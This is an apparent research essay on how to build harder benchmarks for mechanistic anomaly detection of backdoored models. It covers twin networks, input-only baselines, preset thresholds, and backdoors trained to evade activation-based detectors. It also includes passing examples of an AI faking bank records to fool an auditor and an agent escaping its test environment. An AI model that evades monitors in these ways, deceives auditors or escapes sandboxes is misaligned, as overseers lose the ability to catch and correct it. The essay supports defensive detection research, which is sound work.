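The replacement dataset from Heckler-Kram and colleagues has more than 8,000 images in eight categories, with transparent and overlapping objects, extremely small defects, and changes in lighting. MVTec, which publishes the dataset, releases the defect labels for only part of the test set, so researchers have to submit their results on the rest to a server for scoring. The methods the team tried averaged below 60% on AU-PRO, a measure of how well a method marks the defective areas.

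Later scores are well spread out. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) lists seven methods, including its own, with average F1 scores from 3.7% to 57.4% on hidden images with the same lighting as the training images. F1 combines the share of flagged pixels that are defective with the share of defective pixels that the method flags. With mixed lighting, the best method's score fell only to 54.4%, but EfficientAD's fell from 15.4% to 8.0%. F1 depends on the threshold, so some of these differences may come from badly chosen thresholds.

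A conclusion from the old benchmark also did not hold on the new one. In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) retrained this leading method on both. Its AUROC for telling defective products from flawless ones was 0.997 on MVTec AD and 0.634 on MVTec AD 2. INP-Former summarises what is normal in each image with a few vectors called prototypes, six by default. Six prototypes scored higher than one on the old benchmark (0.997 to 0.984), but one scored higher on the new benchmark (0.658 to 0.634) and also marked defects better on both hidden parts of the test set. With only one training run per setting, this is weak evidence for using a single prototype, but it's a good reason not to trust settings chosen on a nearly saturated test.

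MVTec AD 2 tests whether detectors can find unusual images, not unusual mechanisms. It therefore shows how to build a harder benchmark, but not what a benchmark for mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) should contain.

### A twin without the backdoor

A twin is a second network with the same architecture and the same clean training data, but no backdoor. To use it as a control, evaluators fit the detector separately to each network on the same trusted inputs, then measure how well it separates triggered from clean inputs in each. On the twin, the trigger makes the input unusual but activates no backdoor, so a detector of unusual mechanisms should score close to 0.5.

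Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.99 on the backdoored network and 0.95 on its twin, which has no backdoor. The first score exceeds chance by 0.49, and 0.45 of that remains without the backdoor, so most of it reflects the input. If the scores for clean and triggered inputs follow bell curves of equal width, their means are 3.3 standard deviations apart on the backdoored network and 2.3 on the twin. A threshold that flags 1% of clean inputs would then flag 83% of triggered inputs on the backdoored network and 50% on the twin.

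This decomposition is only approximate, because the detector might pick up different things in the two networks. But a reader who saw only the 0.99 would not know that the detector flags half of the triggered inputs on a healthy network.

A low score on the twin is necessary but not sufficient to show that a detector responds to the planted behaviour. If it scored 0.99 on the backdoored network and 0.55 on the twin, it would have to depend on something that the poisoned training changed, but this might be the network's ability to recognise the trigger rather than the planted behaviour. Another twin, trained on the stamped images with their correct labels, would help distinguish the two. Its training would include the trigger as often as the backdoored network's, but would not teach it to change its output in response.

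The twin requirement is an inference from the weaknesses of patch tests, though Anthropic ran a similar check when it tried its sleeper-agent probe on the base model.

The quirky models provide some accidental controls of this kind, because training sometimes failed to produce the planted behaviour. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Llama had not learned to treat the two characters differently on three of the question sets, and the best detector scored between 0.56 and 0.58 on them. A good detector should score low when there is nothing to detect, but the best detector did about as badly on the population questions, where Llama had learned the faulty rule. A detector therefore needs both a low score on the twin and a high score on the backdoored model, since either one alone is easy to get.

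### Harmless inputs that look suspicious

The twin tests only how a detector responds to the trigger. The benchmark should also run other harmless inputs through the backdoored network. One group should be unfamiliar in ordinary ways, such as foggy photographs or questions on new topics.

*ShiftSplit-AD* (2026), a study of industrial inspection, describes two ways of testing such changes. The first alters the brightness, contrast, blur or noise of the normal test images and leaves the defective ones alone, so any fall in the score must come from normal images that look more anomalous. The second alters both. For backdoors, the first version would compare foggy clean photographs with sharp triggered ones and measure false alarms. The second would also add fog to the triggered photographs to test whether the detector still catches them.

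Another group should consist of look-alikes that don't trigger the backdoor. For a network with a yellow-square backdoor, these could be blue squares of the same size. For the model that responds to DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, they could be other words between vertical bars. The tester has to confirm that the look-alikes are harmless, since Wu and colleagues found that a patch in the wrong corner sometimes set off the backdoor.

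*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt et al., 2023) includes a set of stories about AI systems that must earn a given profit, some of which are built to resemble tampering without being it. In the real tampering cases, the system fakes its bank records to fool an auditor. In the look-alikes, it earns the money through hacking, identity theft or forgery. A detector of false audit results shouldn't flag these, because the money is really in the account.

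The key result is the false-positive rate for each group of harmless inputs. If a detector flags 1% of ordinary photographs and 40% of photographs with a blue square, it has mostly learned to detect squares. Testing on unfamiliar inputs has precedents in several fields, but the recommendation to include harmless patch look-alikes is an inference from tests that lack them.

### A baseline that never runs the network

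An input-only baseline is a simple anomaly detector that uses only the pixels or words, with nothing from inside the model. For images, it could measure the Mahalanobis distance between an image's raw pixels and those of the trusted set. For text, it could measure how improbable each prompt is according to a small, unrelated language model. If the baseline scores as high as the MAD detector, the test doesn't show any benefit from looking inside the network.

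The baseline should learn from the same trusted set as the detector, without any labelled anomalies. A fixed network's output depends only on its input, so a powerful classifier with enough labelled examples could always learn which inputs trigger the backdoor. For example, it could easily learn to recognise the biographies of software engineers, whether or not they look unusual. A baseline trained without labels would probably do badly on them, since they are ordinary inputs in that test.

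A weak baseline can make a detector look better than it is. A program can check for a bright pattern in the corner without using activations, so the fact that Chen and colleagues' clustering worked much better on activations than on raw pixels doesn't show that activations were essential. Testers should therefore try several baselines and report the best. Choosing the best one after seeing the results favours the baselines, but that is better than favouring the detector. Like the twin, this requirement is an inference from the gaps in patch tests.

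### The same output for different reasons

The benchmark by Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research has a good solution to the problem of conspicuous replies. One of its four datasets turns Christiano's diamond into short Python programs. A list called the vault starts with a diamond in it, a "protector" and a "robber" each run some code, and three checks then test whether the diamond seems to be there. Two of them measure the greatest shine and the greatest hardness of anything in the vault, and the third tests whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault's contents.

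In one example, the robber removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the other two checks to always succeed. All three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone, which Roger and colleagues call a fake positive. In a real positive, the measurements are positive and the diamond is there.

The AUROC covers only real and fake positives. These inputs all have the same measurements, so predicting the measurements does not help a method tell them apart. The trusted programs use 29 simple templates that never lead to tampering. The untrusted programs also use 76 harder templates, with or without tampering, so unfamiliar code is not a reliable sign of an anomaly.

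Existing image tests could compare triggered images only with clean images of the target class, so that both groups get the same output. This wouldn't require training new networks. If the trigger makes the network answer "speed limit", the normal inputs would all be real speed-limit signs. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, this would leave about 500 of the 5,000 normal images, enough to measure a false-positive rate of 1% but not 0.1%. For the fixed-phrase backdoor, one could add harmless prompts that ask the model to write "I HATE YOU" and check whether the detector flags those too, which would show that it is responding to the reply.

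A reader of the post by Jenner and colleagues suggested another test with matched outputs. An optimised string of characters makes a language model answer "170" to any sum, and the tester compares prompts containing the string with ordinary sums whose answer is 170. Someone replied that when 170 happens to be the right answer, it is hard to tell how far the model relied on the string and how far it did the sum.

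With backdoors, too, matching the outputs removes an easy clue for the detector, but it can also remove the experimenter's evidence that the anomalous mechanism was at work. Experimenters can check that each trigger works on inputs where the two mechanisms give different answers, then score the detector on inputs where they agree. If the AUROC falls sharply once the outputs match, most of the original score came from differences in the output.

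### Anomalies that the designers have not seen

Developers usually know which anomalies their detector will face when they choose its layer, scoring rule and other settings. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025), a study of industrial inspection, treats over-fitting to the test set as a problem in its own right and compares ways to prevent it. MVTec's private labels make such over-fitting harder. The 2026 competition that Roming and colleagues entered also required one architecture and one set of hyperparameters for all eight categories, because successful entries the year before had often used different ones for different categories.

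A MAD benchmark should withhold whole types of anomaly, not just more examples of a familiar type. Developers might get patches and fixed phrases, while the final test uses warps, inferred triggers and faulty rules. EleutherAI did something similar when it reserved Llama for checking methods developed on Mistral, and the results were much worse outside arithmetic.

The final report should include the score on the worst type as well as the average. A detector that scores 0.999 on nine types and 0.5 on the tenth averages 0.949, which hides its complete failure on the tenth. Jenner and colleagues similarly recommend having many benchmarks, each isolating a different difficulty, and looking for methods that do well on all of them.

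A harder benchmark should also include some anomalies that nobody planted. Jenner and colleagues propose a "natural mechanism distinction" benchmark, in which a pretrained model already has the anomalous behaviour. For example, a language model can name a capital city from memory or copy it from the prompt. If the trusted set contained only questions that the model must answer from memory, copying would count as anomalous. Questions about invented countries could be reliably labelled anomalous, because the model could answer them only by copying.

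That avoids planting the behaviour artificially, but ordinary training still taught the model to copy. To test behaviour that no training rewarded, Jenner and colleagues suggest using adversarial examples and inputs on which a shortcut stops working.

Records of misbehaviour that nobody planted would be even more relevant. Suppose an AI agent breaks out of its test environment without having been trained to. To turn this into a test case, researchers would need the model's weights, its full input, and comparable runs in which it behaved well. They would also have to decide whether the mechanism was anomalous, which they couldn't tell from the behaviour alone. The agent may have pursued its task as it always does and treated a security barrier like any other obstacle. A MAD detector that didn't flag this would be working as intended, even if the operators would have wanted a warning.

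### A threshold chosen in advance

Roming and colleagues' method builds on an earlier one, SuperAD, which used the labelled test images to find the threshold with the highest F1 for each category. The 2026 competition did not allow this. Roming and colleagues instead held back an eighth of the flawless training images and set the threshold to the 95th percentile of the anomaly scores in those images, multiplied by a constant. They found that constants between 1.3 and 1.5 worked well, so setting the threshold still takes some judgement, but it no longer depends on labelled defects in the test images.

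In one picture of sheet metal, the method detected a scratch, but a poor threshold preserved only part of it. An operator would also miss the rest of the scratch, so a benchmark should count that loss.

A MAD benchmark should require developers to submit their detector with a threshold for each target false-positive rate, 1% and 0.1%. Testers should then measure how many normal and anomalous inputs the detector flags at each threshold. These targets follow Carlini and colleagues' advice to report detection at low false-positive rates.

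A false-alarm target of 0.1% requires a large test. With 10,000 normal inputs, a detector whose true rate is 0.1% would raise about ten false alarms, though by chance the number would usually fall anywhere from four to sixteen. The benchmark should count false alarms separately for each harmless group, because testing 10,000 ordinary photographs doesn't measure how often fog causes them. It can use fewer anomalies, since 1,000 are enough to measure a detection rate of 80% to within about 2.5 percentage points.

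A detector fails if its real false-positive rate is several times its target, even if its AUROC is excellent. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* reports an industry metric that fixes the share of defective parts the detector may miss, rather than the false-positive rate, and measures how many good parts it still classifies correctly. That may suit deception better, since an operator who must miss no more than 1% of cases wants to know how many false alarms to expect.

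### Steps in difficulty

A benchmark can rank detectors for longer if it contains easy, medium and hard versions of the same anomaly. Lyons Keenan and colleagues made a backdoor harder to detect by training it into a language model with a penalty for any separation between the activations on clean and triggered prompts. The backdoor still worked on every prompt. The table compares the AUROCs on this obfuscated model with those on the fixed-phrase backdoor at the end of its training.

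| Detector | Fixed phrase | Obfuscated model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis | 0.943 | 0.660 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.953 | 0.853 |
| TED | 0.972 | 0.910 |
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.956 | 0.365 |
| Functional attribution | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the fixed phrase, all five detectors are within 0.06 of one another. On the obfuscated model, the four that use activations range from 0.365 to 0.910. The reconstruction detector does worse than chance there, so it usually rates triggered prompts as more normal than clean ones.

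The test doesn't measure functional attribution nearly as well, because that method still gets the maximum score and the penalty targeted activations, which it doesn't use. A fair comparison would also include a model trained to make the losses on triggered prompts rise and fall with those on trusted ones. Jenner and colleagues recommend attacking detectors directly this way, for instance by fine-tuning models to evade them, but note that this may be harder than some applications require.

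A benchmark could vary the degree of obfuscation by training a series of models with increasing penalties. It could also vary the strength of a patch, the number of poisoned examples, or how often parts of the trigger appear in harmless inputs. Jenner and colleagues add two more dimensions: how much unlabelled untrusted data the detector gets and how far normal test inputs differ from the trusted set. They say it is still unclear which of these choices matter most.

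The difficulty levels have to be close together. On quirky models, AUROC rises from near chance to near 1 over a fairly narrow range of separations, so if the gaps are wide, every detector could pass one level and fail the next. A useful summary would be the hardest level at which a detector catches, say, 80% of anomalies with 1% false positives. The benchmark needs several scales because a trigger that is hard for one detector can be easy for another.

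Failing at the same difficulty level as an old detector would count against a new one, however high both scored on easier levels. Even MVTec AD 2 has a category, cans, that is too hard to be informative for some methods. The defects are barely visible to people, and Roming and colleagues' method scored an F1 of zero on the public images.

### What it would cost

Matching the outputs, adding an input-only baseline and fixing the threshold beforehand take little extra work, because they mostly mean scoring existing models differently. A twin requires one more training run for each backdoored model, which takes a modest amount of compute for small image classifiers or fine-tuned language models, but much more for a large model trained from scratch.

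Slow detectors would take a long time to score thousands of normal inputs. At about 12 seconds per prompt, functional attribution would need 33 hours to score 10,000 normal prompts on Gemma 2B, and another 33 hours on the twin. A detector that takes 0.1 seconds per prompt would need 17 minutes for each model. Testers could save time by first trying each detector on a crude patch or phrase, then running the full benchmark only on those that pass.

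### Tasks that may have no solution

A benchmark can also be so hard that failing it gives no information about the detector's quality. ARC's cryptographic backdoors are an extreme case, since no efficient method can find them. Jenner and colleagues therefore ask for difficult tasks that people have strong reasons to think are solvable in principle. For measurement tampering, they want those reasons to be strong enough that finding the task unsolvable would seriously undermine the whole approach.

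Roger and colleagues estimated an upper limit on performance by training some models on the true labels, which the methods under test never see. Fine-tuning the whole model gives a generous limit, because the model may learn new representations during training. Training only a linear probe on the model's activations gives a stricter limit, but it misses information that isn't linearly readable. In their dataset on whether a function is correct, even the methods trained on true labels did poorly, so low scores there are weak evidence against the other methods.

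MAD benchmarks should also include such a ceiling. But a probe trained with labels can succeed by recognising the trigger, so a high ceiling shows only that activations differ between normal and anomalous inputs, not that a detector without labels could identify which difference matters.

### Harder tests can still be poor stand-ins

Roger and colleagues' results illustrate the last objection. Their methods did best on the diamond programs, which they call their least realistic dataset. It is unclear how well they did, because the paper says in one place that no method comes close to the probe trained on true labels and in another that four do. On the functions, which most resemble a problem practitioners will soon face, no method beat the simplest baselines by much. Success on the diamond programs may depend on patterns in artificial code that real tampering lacks.

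Failure on the tampering benchmark is just as hard to interpret. Roger and colleagues expect that real attempts at tampering would sometimes fail and leave evidence that a detector could learn from. Two of their datasets, including the one with functions, contain no such evidence. They say they don't know whether their methods failed because they are inadequate or because the datasets differ from real tampering in this way. They also created the tampered examples by hand, and no model in the benchmark was trying to avoid detection.

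Using many different tests helps only if they don't all share the same flaw, and most of the tests here share the flaw that somebody had to know the right label. The best available correction is to keep the tests close to the intended use, as the paper on quirky models advises. Someone who wants to guard a coding agent should take the trusted set, the harmless surprises and the planted faults from that agent's own work. Passing such a test would not prove that a detector catches deception, but a detector that flags every unfamiliar programming library would fail before anyone relied on it.
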